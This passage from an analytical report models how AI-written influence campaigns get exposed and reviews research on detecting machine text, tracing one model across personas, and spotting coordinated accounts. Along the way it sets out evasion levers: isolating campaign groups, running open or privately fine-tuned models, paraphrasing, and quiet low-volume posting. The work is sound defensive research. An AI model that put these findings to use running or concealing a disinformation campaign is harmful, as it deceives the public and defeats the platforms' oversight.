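A linkage probability ℓ of 10% removes nearly all the benefit of running many campaigns. When successes are rare, most campaigns end in exposure, and on average the tenth exposure ends all the others. The operator therefore gets about ten attempts with a 1% chance of success each, which gives a total chance of a little under 10%. However many campaigns it runs, the operator can have a better than even chance of success only if ℓ is below μ/λ, which is about 1% here. This threshold is lower for a less persuasive model, so its campaigns have to be better separated.

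The ceiling has the same form as the worst case for correlated attempts, with ℓ in place of ρ. In that case a shared flaw means the campaigns will fail from the start, whereas here any of them might have succeeded if it had lasted longer. The parameter ℓ also differs from a beta factor, which fixes how often common causes affect a component regardless of the size of the group. In the race, shared endings occur at rate nλℓ, so they become more frequent as the operator adds campaigns.

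Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a published relative of the case where any exposure ends everything. In his model a single leak from any participant destroys a conspiracy. If each of N people leaks with probability p per year, the chance of failure within t years is

$$L=1-e^{-t\,[1-(1-p)^{N}]}.$$

He used three exposed scandals, including the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, to estimate that p is between 4 and 245 in a million. In his model, adding participants always makes failure more likely, because the model includes no goal that extra people could help to reach. His figures can't be used to estimate λ, because they cover only leaks from inside, and an invented persona can't become a whistle-blower.

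### When adding campaigns lowers the chance

So far, λ has stayed the same however many campaigns there are. In practice, more campaigns may make each one easier to catch, because investigators have more text to compare and moderators have more complaints to connect. Suppose that ℓ is 0.1 and that each additional campaign raises λ by 1% of its original value. The operator's chance then peaks at 7.1% with about 25 campaigns. It falls to 4.8% with 100 campaigns and to 0.9% with 1,000, which is lower than with a single campaign. Without linkage, the operator's chance would keep growing despite the same rise in λ, but more slowly than if λ were constant, reaching 40% with 100 campaigns and 60% with 1,000.

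The obvious response for an operator is to keep groups of campaigns separate. With ten groups of ten campaigns, ℓ = 0.1 within each group and no links between groups, each group has a 6.3% chance of success, and the chance that at least one group succeeds is 48%. When the same hundred campaigns are all linked, the chance of success is 9.2%.

Separating the groups makes them harder to coordinate. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, describe a constant dilemma for covert organisations between staying secret and coordinating their members. Groups with no contact can't share the messages that work best, and Schroeder and colleagues expect such sharing to be one of the advantages of swarms. Unless the operator pays for different models, the groups also still run on the same weights.

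Linkage also depends on which part of an operation someone finds. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes models that assign each member of a covert network a probability of exposure and the fraction of the network that stays hidden if that member is detected. In one version, detecting a member reveals everyone directly connected to them. If 99 members all connect only to one hub, catching an ordinary member leaves 98% of the network hidden, while catching the hub exposes all of it. For campaigns run by one model, the hub might be the controller software or the operator's account with the provider. The single ℓ in the race averages over such cases.

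### What the race leaves out

An operator can launch new campaigns after earlier ones are exposed. Ten successive waves of ten campaigns would have the same 48% chance as ten separate groups if nothing learned from one wave helped to catch the next. That condition is hard to meet if every wave uses the same model and the platform keeps examples of its text.

When there is a deadline, running more campaigns raises the chance that one succeeds in time, even if any exposure ends them all, but only up to s. Suppose s is 1% and each campaign has a 10% chance of either succeeding or being caught before election day. A single campaign then has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in time. With a hundred campaigns, at least one will almost certainly succeed or be caught before the vote, so the chance of success rises to about 1%.

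Success and exposure are also less clear-cut than the comparison to a race suggests. A campaign may change some minds before anyone catches it, and exposing it doesn't necessarily change them back. Exposing one campaign may also reveal only some of the others.

The constant rates are probably the least realistic assumption. They make the race memoryless, so a campaign that has run for a year is no more likely to be caught tomorrow than one that began today. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* makes the same assumption about leaks when the number of conspirators is constant. But a persona that has posted for a year gives a detector a year of text to examine.

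### Why more text helps the detector

How well any detector can judge a single text is limited by the total variation distance, δ, between human and machine writing. This is the largest difference in probability that the two sources give to any set of texts, and it is 0 when the two are identical. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. For a single text, the best possible AUROC is at most ½ + δ − δ²/2, or just under 0.6 when δ is 0.1. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, explain how other researchers had used this bound to argue that detection must fail as models come to write more like people.

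Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has more than one text, and give a Twitter account as their example. They show that to reach an AUROC of ε, the best possible detector needs a number of independent texts

$$k=\Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}\right),$$

where Ω means "at least some constant times". Halving the distance between human and machine writing quadruples the text the detector needs. Raising the target from 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles it. As long as δ is above zero, some finite amount of text is enough.

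Weak evidence adds up over many posts. Suppose 60% of a model's posts end with a question, compared with 40% of people's posts. Someone who judges from one post will be wrong 40% of the time. But each post that ends with a question multiplies the odds in favour of the model by 1.5, and each post that doesn't divides them by 1.5. A hundred posts by the model will typically include 60 that end with a question and 40 that don't. The 20 extra multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Someone who checks whether more than half of the hundred posts end with a question will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

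If the figures are 52% and 48% instead, a hundred typical posts multiply the odds by only 1.4, and it takes 2,500 posts to multiply them by about 3,000. The gap is a fifth as wide, so the detector needs 25 times as much text. Few personas write 2,500 posts, but 25 personas with 100 posts each reach that total together. Spreading the writing over many personas therefore protects the operator only while investigators don't know which accounts to pool.

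Both calculations assume that posts are independent and that people are all alike, and neither assumption is quite true. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent texts, where the number of texts needed rises with the strength of the dependence and the size of each related group. Ten posts about one football match provide less evidence than ten on different subjects. Differences between people are harder to deal with. A person who happens to end 60% of posts with a question will look like the model, and checking more of that person's posts will only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

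It also matters how evidence from different posts is combined. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, warn against flagging an account as soon as any of its posts looks machine-written. With a detector that correctly classifies 99% of human posts, this rule would wrongly flag 63% of human accounts after a hundred posts, because each post is another chance for an error, just as each attempt gives an operator another chance of success.

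Their alternative resembles a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1, compares the detector's score for each new post with its score for a text known to be human, and bets on the difference. If the source is human, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The test can also ignore differences below a set size, because people write differently from one another.

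Chen and Wang tried the test on real news about the 2024 Olympics and on fake articles by three Google models. With ideal settings, the best versions of the test recognised a model after about 100 texts. When the test had to estimate its settings from the first few samples, the best versions did only slightly worse, but many others needed about 300 texts. News articles are longer than most social media posts, so the test might need considerably more posts from a persona.

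Other experiments also find that more text makes detection easier. Chakraborty and colleagues raised a simple detector's AUROC from 73% to 97% by giving it two texts instead of one, though the texts came from GPT-2, a model from 2019. Paraphrasing made detection harder in their tests, but longer texts still helped. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer models and finds that longer passages also make it easier to tell which model wrote them. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) applies the idea to whole accounts by summarising the detector scores of all a user's tweets, using figures such as the average, the spread and the share above a threshold.

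### From the model to the operator

Pooling can make an investigator nearly certain that a particular model wrote an account's posts. But it doesn't show who asked for them, and honest people use the same models. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites an estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population was using generative AI by early 2026.

On a hypothetical platform with a million accounts, 100 belong to campaigns run by one model, and a tenth of the honest users also write with that model. If the platform could recognise the model's text without error, it would flag the 100 campaign accounts and 99,990 honest ones, so only about one flagged account in a thousand would belong to a campaign.

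Collecting more posts won't improve this, because the fingerprint already shows perfectly whether a model wrote an account's posts. A model wrote the posts of every campaign account and of one honest account in ten, so this evidence can multiply the odds that an account belongs to a campaign by at most ten. The factor of 3,300 in the earlier example applied instead to the odds that a model wrote the posts.

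A tenth is probably too high for one model's share of short posts on X, but not absurdly so. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports figures from the detection company Pangram for April to June 2026. Of the posts on X that Pangram scanned, 9% of those with 50 to 250 words were fully AI-generated, as were 29% of the longer ones. These figures cover all models together and count posts rather than users. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* explains that they come from people who chose to install Pangram's browser extension and share their results. Pangram also found that people are more willing to use AI in professional settings under their real names than on casual, anonymous platforms, so an AI-written post is not good evidence that the person behind it is hiding their identity.

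The share of honest users who use the model varies a lot from place to place. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for machine-written text in long Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024, using a cautious threshold. Such text peaked at 8.5% of a month's comments in a forum for teenagers but never passed 1.3% in the politics forum. A fingerprint is more useful where few honest people use the model. But even if only 1% of the million users used it, the campaign accounts would make up just 1% of those flagged.

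That advantage is probably shrinking. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable webpages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a lower figure of 10% of English-language pages in July, and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Pew counts the pages that one detector flags, whereas Visokay and colleagues correct for detectors' mistakes.

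### Evidence that could close the gap

To trace accounts that use the model to the operator, investigators need evidence that honest users of the model rarely produce. Coordinated posting would be such evidence if 80 of the 100 campaign accounts repeatedly posted the same link within a minute of one another, and only one honest account in 10,000 did so by chance, whether or not its owner used the model.

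| Evidence in the hypothetical | Campaign accounts found | Honest accounts found | Share belonging to campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fingerprint alone | 100 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| Matching links and times alone | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Both | 80 | 10 | 89% |

The fingerprint is nearly useless alone, but it removes nine-tenths of the false alarms that the posting pattern leaves. It removes that many only if the two kinds of evidence are independent among honest users. Employees who use their firm's AI subscription to help share its announcements, for example, would show both the fingerprint and the posting pattern. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors against honest people who post as often as bots do, because tests against randomly chosen users tend to make detectors look better than they are.

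The order of the investigation also matters. Suppose investigators find twenty accounts that appeared on the same day and attack the same candidate. Learning afterward that all twenty write with one model gives them new evidence, but it would not if they had found the accounts by searching for that model's text.

Account and network evidence becomes more important as AI-generated text gets harder to detect. *When Detection Fails* (2025) describes a cheap way to train a model further on social media posts, which made its output virtually undetectable under realistic conditions. It recommends that people looking for campaigns also examine account details, posting frequency and signs of coordination.

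An operator's mistakes can reveal much more than the model's style, as one pro-Russian campaign shows. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied 2,646 French articles from 84 of the campaign's websites. To identify the model, they had seven candidates rewrite the articles, on the theory that a model changes machine-written text less than human text. The results fitted the Llama 3 family, which another investigation had already named, but they also fitted two Mistral models. Even a clear result would have pointed only to models that anyone can download.

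The websites had also accidentally published parts of the model's working. Icard and colleagues used another language model to count these leaks and found them on roughly 50 of the 84 sites. Some were stray English phrases, but one article ended with a checklist in which the model confirmed that it had condemned Macron, praised Putin and left out the names of other media. Very few of the many honest people who use Llama would give it those instructions. Nearly 10% of the articles also shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in the mainstream French press.

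The provider of a hosted model may not need a fingerprint, because its records can connect a text to the customer who requested it. Even if such discoveries are rare, they can limit the operator's chance in the race. If one exposure in twenty comes from someone who can find every other campaign, and the other nineteen reveal no other campaigns, ℓ is 0.05. With s at 1%, the operator's chance can't exceed about 17%, however many campaigns it runs. Using an open model removes this risk, as Olejnik argues, and ℓ then depends on what else the campaigns have in common.

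## Experiments on recognising one model behind different personas

An operator who runs a downloaded model leaves no records with a provider, so investigators who want to know whether one model writes for several personas have to rely on the posts and the accounts that publish them. The model fingerprint is the part of a signature that comes from the underlying model and shows in its text. It consists of statistical habits. A model may use "overall" or "according to" more often than other models do, for example, but many people and other models use those words too, so one use of them doesn't identify the model. The fingerprint can link two personas only if it persists when the persona changes and each persona has published enough text to show it.

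### From word counts to a named model

Source attribution is the task of identifying which model wrote a text. Researchers usually give every candidate model the same prompts, so that the subject of an answer gives no clue to its source. They then convert each answer into a list of numbers, called features. Many features are counts of words or of short sequences called n-grams. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" are useful to count because every writer needs them, whatever the subject. Word n-grams are runs of n consecutive words, and character n-grams are runs of n consecutive characters, which also capture punctuation and word endings. Other features record sentence length, headings or bullet points. Researchers can also use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from the whole text, so that similar texts get similar lists.

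Some features are more informative than others. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) ranks words by their pointwise mutual information with each model,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,m)=\log\frac{\Pr(m\mid x)}{\Pr(m)},$$

where x is a word and m a model. Suppose five models wrote equal numbers of texts, and one of them wrote 80% of the texts that contain a certain word. Finding the word in a new text makes that model four times as likely to be the author, and the PMI is log 4.

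A classifier combines many such clues. In logistic regression, a common choice, each model m has a constant b and a list of weights w, one for every feature. The probability that m wrote a text with features x is

$$\Pr(m\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,w_m\cdot x+b_m}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j\cdot x+b_j}},$$

where w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit a set of texts whose sources are known. Another approach is to train a language model to name the source directly from the text, so that nobody has to choose the features.

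Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) took this more powerful approach in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, using 2024 versions of five chat models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek). After training on 10,000 answers from each model, their classifier identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% by guessing. In a similar test with four open models, accuracy stayed above 88% when the test prompts came from a different source than the training prompts.

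To find out which features identified a model, the researchers removed or scrambled parts of the text and retrained the classifier. It still reached 88.9% accuracy without punctuation and with the words in random order, so most of the information lies in which words a model uses. Claude, for example, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the other models. The classifier reached 73.1% from headings, bold type and lists alone, but formatting is of little use on platforms where people post plain text.

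### How much survives rewriting

An operator may edit what a model writes or pass it through another model. When Sun and colleagues had a second model reword every answer, the classifier's accuracy fell only to 91.4%. It was 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after the second model cut each answer to a one-paragraph summary. These results show that rewritten answers still contain information that identifies the original model. However, the classifier had trained on answers that the second model had rewritten in the same way, so an investigator who trained a classifier only on ordinary answers might not find that information.

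Modarres and colleagues studied newer models and removed more of the clues. They gave 799 open-ended prompts to eight models from different families, including Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1, and used logistic regression to identify which model wrote each response. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For the stripped versions in the table, they removed some words from each end and all formatting, capital letters, punctuation and emojis.

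| Version of the text | Layout and punctuation | Grammar and vocabulary statistics | Word and character n-grams | Embedding | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 52% | 61% | 80% | 66% | 81% |
| Stripped | 26% | 50% | 68% | 51% | 67% |
| Fully paraphrased | 48% | 53% | 68% | 58% | 72% |
| Paraphrased and stripped | 23% | 42% | 54% | 42% | 56% |

The n-grams hold up best, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding about word choice. Even in the bottom row, the classifier is right more than four times as often as guessing. The 81% for raw text is lower than the 97% Sun and colleagues got with older models, but this does not mean that newer models are harder to tell apart, because Modarres and colleagues had eight candidates instead of five, fewer than 800 answers from each model, and a simpler classifier. With a similarly simple classifier, Sun and colleagues got 85.5%.

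The model's task affects how easily it can be recognised as much as later editing does. In one test, Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on three sets of prompts and tried it on a fourth, which contained five kinds of task. It recognised the source of 95% of the arguments and pieces of advice and 88% of the creative writing. Accuracy was only 36% when the models rewrote a text and 39% when they combined several sources, because most of the content was already fixed. A persona that argues with strangers in its own words should therefore be easier to trace to its model than a sham news site that rewords other people's articles.

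Language is another obstacle, because models' habits in Persian and Chinese are recognisable but differ from their habits in English. When Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier in one of the three languages and tested it in another, it was right between 20% and 39% of the time using every feature that could carry over. Sun and colleagues reported 91.8% after translation, but their classifier had trained on Chinese translations. An investigator trying to connect a Polish campaign with a Brazilian one would probably need samples of the model's Polish and Portuguese.

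Subtracting what all eight models' answers to a prompt had in common raised accuracy across languages to 45–59%. But this requires every candidate model to answer the same prompt, and an investigator looking at a stranger's post does not know the prompt.

### What this means for short posts

A standard post on X has room for about fifty words. Given fifty words of paraphrased and stripped text, Modarres and colleagues' classifier identified the right model 22% of the time if the words came from the beginning or middle of an answer and 27% if they came from the end. The classifier is therefore close to useless on a single post that an operator has disguised.

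A model is easier to recognise when it writes without a persona. Sun and colleagues asked four open models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and their classifier named the right model 93% of the time, compared with 96.3% for answers of any length. However, the classifier was trained on thousands of examples, and the models were answering as chatbots. The five chat models could be identified about half the time from only the first token of an answer, which is a word or part of one, because models tend to open in set ways, such as ChatGPT's "Certainly". A model posing as an angry voter would be unlikely to begin like that, so a classifier that relies on such openings would do worse on a persona's posts.

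Investigators can identify the model behind an account more reliably when the account has many posts. Suppose a classifier picks the right model for 22% of an account's posts and each of the other seven models for about 11%. If the posts are independent, the model it picks most often over a hundred posts will be the right one roughly 90% of the time.

The calculation depends on the classifier's mistakes being spread evenly across the other models. If it mistakes the model for a closely related one in 30% of posts and identifies it correctly in 22%, a longer posting history only makes the wrong answer look more certain. An investigator would need to measure these error rates beforehand, on posts like the ones under investigation.

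### When the persona changes

A direct test would train a classifier on text that several models wrote as some personas, then check whether it recognises the same models writing as other personas. Olejnik's 11,520 replies by four models in eight personas would suit this test, but he did not use them for attribution. Other experiments each cover part of the question.

In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) tested whether models can be identified from their writing when their names are hidden. He was studying a system in which several models assess political statements. Models in such systems may favour the work of certain other models, and hiding names is one remedy. He had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analyse 55 statements five times, added texts by other models as an "unknown" class, and trained a small language model to classify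 the texts by source.

He measured success by F1, which combines the share of a model's texts that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.991 when no statement appeared in both the training and test data, and 0.978 on 24 entirely new statements. Some of the clues are crude, such as the phrase "not verifiable as stated", which GPT-5.2 repeats across many analyses.

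Labelled examples made the models easier to recognise. When Dietrich asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of the four models had written a text, it scored 0.705 without examples and 0.996 after seeing 40 labelled analyses. In a small trial, Llama 3.3 scored about 0.2 without examples. Ordinary readers, who also have no labelled examples, may do badly too.

Anonymisation removed the models' names but did not change how they wrote. All the models had the same instructions and analytical role, so the experiment does not test whether the fingerprint persists across personas. If GPT-5.2 had to write as a sarcastic pensioner, its stock phrase would probably be the first feature to disappear.

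In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from memory under neutral, left-leaning and conservative personas. They then compared articles that the same model had written on the same subject under different personas. Only 4% to 17% of all the three-word sequences in a pair of articles appeared in both, but the frequencies of 100 function words had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions. Saeed and Razniewski take this as confirmation that the model's identity stays stable across personas.

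The figure proves little without a comparison between models. All the pairs in their table come from a single model, either GPT-5-mini or Llama 3.3, and the table has no similarity between a GPT article and a Llama article on the same subject. Any two English texts are likely to score high, because a few very common words dominate the measure. Imagine two writers who use "the", "of", "and", "to" and "in" at these rates:

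| Uses per 1,000 words | the | of | and | to | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First writer | 60 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Second writer | 50 | 35 | 35 | 20 | 25 |

Their rates differ by 17% to 25% on every word, a large difference in style, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98. If articles by different models also score about 0.97, the similarity that Saeed and Razniewski found comes from the English language and the encyclopedic form. Function words may still help identify the model, as Claude's sparing use of "the" suggests, but an experiment would have to show that different personas of one model are more alike than the same persona in two models.

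Their other results are mixed. Llama 3.3 kept nearly the same section headings across personas, with an overlap of 0.77 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5-mini changed almost all of them. How much of a model's style carries over between personas thus seems to depend on the model. The personas also changed the vocabulary. In one comparison of articles on Dutch colonisation, those in the left-leaning voice contained on average 5.6 more words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" per 1,000 words than those in the conservative voice. Word choice is the best clue in Modarres and colleagues' experiment, so a classifier that has only seen a model's default voice may lose accuracy when the model takes on a political one.

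### Does the persona matter more than the model?

Olejnik found that the persona shapes behaviour more than the model does, but this does not necessarily rule out a model fingerprint. The finding rests mainly on scores for how well each reply fitted its persona, and the choice of model accounted for at most 5% of the variation in these scores.

But all four models could do what the instructions asked, so one would expect similar scores even if their writing styles were recognisably different. Olejnik's less prominent measurements suggest such differences. The choice of model accounted for 38% of the variation in how often replies to an original post kept to the requested length, and for 47% when the replies answered a counter-argument. When replying to an original post, Gemini Nano came within 20% of the requested length in about a quarter of its replies, and Qwen 3 in only 3%. The model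 also accounted for 21% of the variation in a measure of vocabulary diversity for replies to an original post and 36% for replies to a counter-argument, although the smaller figure could be due to chance.

His finding therefore does not rule out a fingerprint. Readers may mainly notice the persona, while a classifier finds regularities that readers would ignore. His experiment cannot show whether those regularities are strong enough to identify the model in replies of about 300 characters. He advises defenders to look at behaviour and coordination instead of trying to fingerprint models.

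### Imitating particular people

A model might drop more of its own habits if the operator gives it samples of a real person's writing, not just a description. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested this with six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers who each wrote in a consistent style, showed the models a sample of each person's writing, and asked for a text in the same style. Some prompts were simple and others included detailed guidance on style.

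An embedding designed to capture writing style measured how close each imitation was to the original. Two reviews by the same person were on average 0.20 apart and two by different people 0.37, so an imitation within about 0.26 of the original counted as a success. Most models had difficulty meeting this threshold. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than people repeat themselves.

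For most models, the imitations were well separated from the reviewers' own texts, and Gupta and Ishihara's attempts to sort the texts by source also suggested that each model has its own preferred words and phrases. This is the best evidence here that a model's fingerprint survives a change of voice, since each model was imitating a hundred different people. The conditions also favoured the models, because consistent writers turned out to be easier to imitate. However, the original reviews were about 700 words long, many times the length of a typical post.

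Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, studied less formal writing, namely emails, text messages and tweets. They had GPT-4o rewrite a passage in the style of each of many people, and tested the results with six methods that forensic linguists use to decide whether a person wrote a disputed text. GPT-4o did not imitate people well enough to pass. Some methods rejected its imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, partly because its vocabulary was more varied and less predictable. The Twitter passage was many tweets joined together, about 500 tokens in all, so the result applies to a collection of posts, not a single one.

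An invented persona does not have to match a real person, so a poor imitation does not by itself endanger a campaign. The experiments matter to an operator because they show how readily a model falls back on its own habits, even when given a sample of someone else's writing. A short description of an imaginary voter would probably change those habits less than a writing sample does.

Both studies looked at simple prompting, which takes the least effort. More determined attempts can disguise authorship better. Gupta and Ishihara cite experiments by Alperin and colleagues in which strategic attacks on authorship verification systems succeeded up to 78% of the time when the aim was to impersonate someone and up to 92% when it was to hide the author.

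### When the model is not on the list

Most of these classifiers choose from a fixed list of models. If the true source is not on the list, they pick another model, and often the same one for most of the source's texts. Sun and colleagues showed this by leaving one model at a time out of training. A classifier not trained on Grok attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and one not trained on DeepSeek attributed 76% of DeepSeek's answers to Microsoft's Phi-4. Investigators who trusted such a result would blame the wrong model, and testing more posts would not correct the error.

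Dietrich's "unknown" class is meant to deal with this problem, and his classifier recognised it almost as well as the named models. He says the classifier had not seen the models in that class, but the training data included examples labelled "unknown". It is therefore unclear whether the classifier can recognise a model absent from its training data or has only learned a fifth style.

An operator can also train an existing model further and keep the new version private. *When Detection Fails* reports how this affects the easier task of telling AI-written tweets from human ones, where guessing is right half the time. A detector trained on GPT-4o's tweets was right 99.9% of the time. After GPT-4o was trained further on real tweets, even a detector with examples from the new version was right only 71.6% of the time, and the accuracy of the commercial detector GPTZero fell from 94.5% to 49.4%.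 People were right 54% of the time.

Examples from a close relative of the private model help a detector, but less than examples from the private model itself. For one small Llama model trained on tweets, a detector was 86.4% accurate with examples from that model, 78.2% with examples from a sister model that differed only in how many tweets it had trained on, and 56.1% with examples from the original Llama.

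These experiments show that a privately trained model can write tweets that are hard to tell from human ones, but they don't test whether two accounts using that model resemble each other. Sun and colleagues' work on training data suggests that they might. When the researchers trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. When they trained two copies of one base model on answers by two different models, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. So further training can replace one fingerprint with another. An operator who runs every persona on the same private model may give them all the same new fingerprint, one that investigators have no record of.

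Smaller changes to a model may leave much of its fingerprint in place. Modarres and colleagues compared pairs of Llama models and could tell which of the two had written a text only 61% to 72% of the time, against 50% by guessing. They also adapted a Llama and a Qwen model to mathematics at varying strengths. Stronger adaptation made the adapted model easier to tell from the original, but for Llama, neighbouring strengths remained nearly indistinguishable. This similarity makes it harder to identify the exact version, but it can help link personas, because an operator who moves from one version to the next may still produce text with many of the same traits.

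A smaller model that learns from a larger one can still have a very different fingerprint from its teacher. Modarres and colleagues could tell teacher from student 75% of the time for one Llama pair and over 99% of the time for a Mistral pair.

Investigators don't have to identify the model to link accounts. Zeng and Nini's methods need only writing samples, not a list of candidate models, and similar methods could compare one account with another. Nobody in these experiments tried this with several personas of one private model, and such a comparison would also link the accounts of honest people who use the same model.

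There is strong evidence that investigators can recognise a known model from long answers in a language they have sampled, and the evidence for long texts in imitated voices is promising. A few disguised posts are too little to identify even a known model, though a long posting history may be enough. If the model is unknown, a classifier that picks from a fixed list of models can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so comparing the accounts with one another makes more sense.

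## Experiments on detecting coordinated campaigns written by one model

Coordination detection finds groups of accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent, whether or not a model wrote their posts. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) presents a general method and tests it on five Twitter campaigns, in settings including US elections, the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrency manipulation. An investigator chooses a kind of trace, such as images, hashtag sequences, retweets or posting times, and links accounts that have suspiciously many of these traces in common. The method needs no examples of known campaigns.

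### Too similar to be independent

How much sharing is suspicious depends on how much independent accounts would share. Suppose two accounts each post ten times a day at random moments. A day has 720 two-minute windows, so the accounts would post in the same window about twice in two weeks. If they do so sixty times, chance is not a plausible explanation. But real people react to the same events, such as a football match or an air raid, so the investigator has to estimate how often ordinary accounts coincide for such reasons. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run these detectors continuously and submit them to public audits, but they concede that genuine grassroots movements also come in bursts and are hard to tell apart from AI swarms.

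If one model with one plan directs a hundred accounts, the behaviour of one account helps predict the behaviour of the others. These detectors measure that dependence to identify the accounts as a group. The same dependence is a reason to expect the accounts to succeed or fail together, which weakens the argument that many low-effort attempts make success likely. However, similar behaviour is an imperfect guide to shared failure, because two campaigns that look nothing alike can still have the same fatal flaw.

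Most detectors look for accounts that push the same message. Such accounts usually belong to one campaign, which counts as one attempt, so experiments with these detectors are better evidence of how easily a campaign is exposed than of the linkage probability.

### Invented campaigns in real Telegram data

On a real platform, nobody knows for certain which accounts belong to a campaign, so it is hard to say how many a detector missed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) solved this in *TeleTwin* by adding invented campaigns to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels between March and August 2025, a period that included the Iran–Israel war. Without posting anything on Telegram, they inserted groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels into two-week stretches of this record, using the open model Qwen2.5-72B to write all the channels' messages.

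Each invented channel imitated the writing style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about the news, plus posts promoting the campaign's story, usually four a day. Some stories named invented organisations, such as a relief group accused of diverting aid convoys, and others were vague rumours that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The researchers built 20 kinds of campaign, which differed in wording, timing, size, language and use of links, and generated each kind three times.

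They then ran five detectors. Three used older signals: identical text within an hour, the same web link within an hour, and posts in the same two-minute windows. A lexical detector matched posts that shared many words and word pairs. A semantic detector converted each post into an embedding that represents its meaning in either English or Russian, and matched posts made within six hours of each other if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85.

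A raw count of matches would favour big news channels, which cover the same events and post constantly. The researchers therefore divided the number of matches between two channels, c, by a measure of how much the channels post,

$$w_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}},$$

where n is a channel's number of original posts. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest links. Suppose two campaign channels publish 196 posts each and have 56 matches. Their link is 0.29. Two news channels with 3,000 posts each and 150 matches have a link of only 0.05.

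The table gives the AUC for three of the campaigns, each with ten channels. AUC is the same measure as the text detectors' AUROC, and here it is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign channel scores higher than a randomly chosen real one.

| Detector | Copied text, posted together, four a day | Reworded text, posted over six hours, four a day | A vague rumour in each persona's voice, one a day |
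|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Shared links | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Posting times | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Lexical similarity | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Semantic similarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Each of the three older detectors finds only the trace it was designed for. The link detector does no better than chance here because none of these campaigns used links, but it was perfect on campaigns that did. The older detectors are still useful, since *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found that coordinated accounts still relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting. But they offer little protection against a model that words every post differently.

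The semantic detector reached an AUC of 1.00 on every campaign that published four story posts per channel per day. The result was the same when half the channels wrote in Russian and when the campaign ran during the war, the period when real channels were busiest. AI can easily vary the wording of posts, but this variety did not hide the coordination between channels in these campaigns.

On reworded campaigns, the lexical detector's AUC rose with the number of channels, from 0.63 with five to 0.88 with ten and 0.95 with twenty. This partly supports the idea that a bigger operation makes each of its parts easier to catch, though only within a single campaign. Part of the rise comes from the scoring, which adds up five links even though a channel in a group of five has only four partners.

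### What a high AUC can hide

The quiet campaigns, which posted one vague rumour per channel per day, were much harder to find than an AUC of 0.87 suggests. An average campaign channel outranked 87% of the real channels, but there were about 195 real channels, so about 25 still ranked above it. Analysts start at the top of the list, so a more useful measure is precision, the share of flagged channels that belong to the campaign. Across the three versions of this campaign, one of the 30 channels in the semantic detector's top tens belonged to the campaign, a precision of 0.03. A quiet campaign that used reworded text instead of personas had an AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.10.

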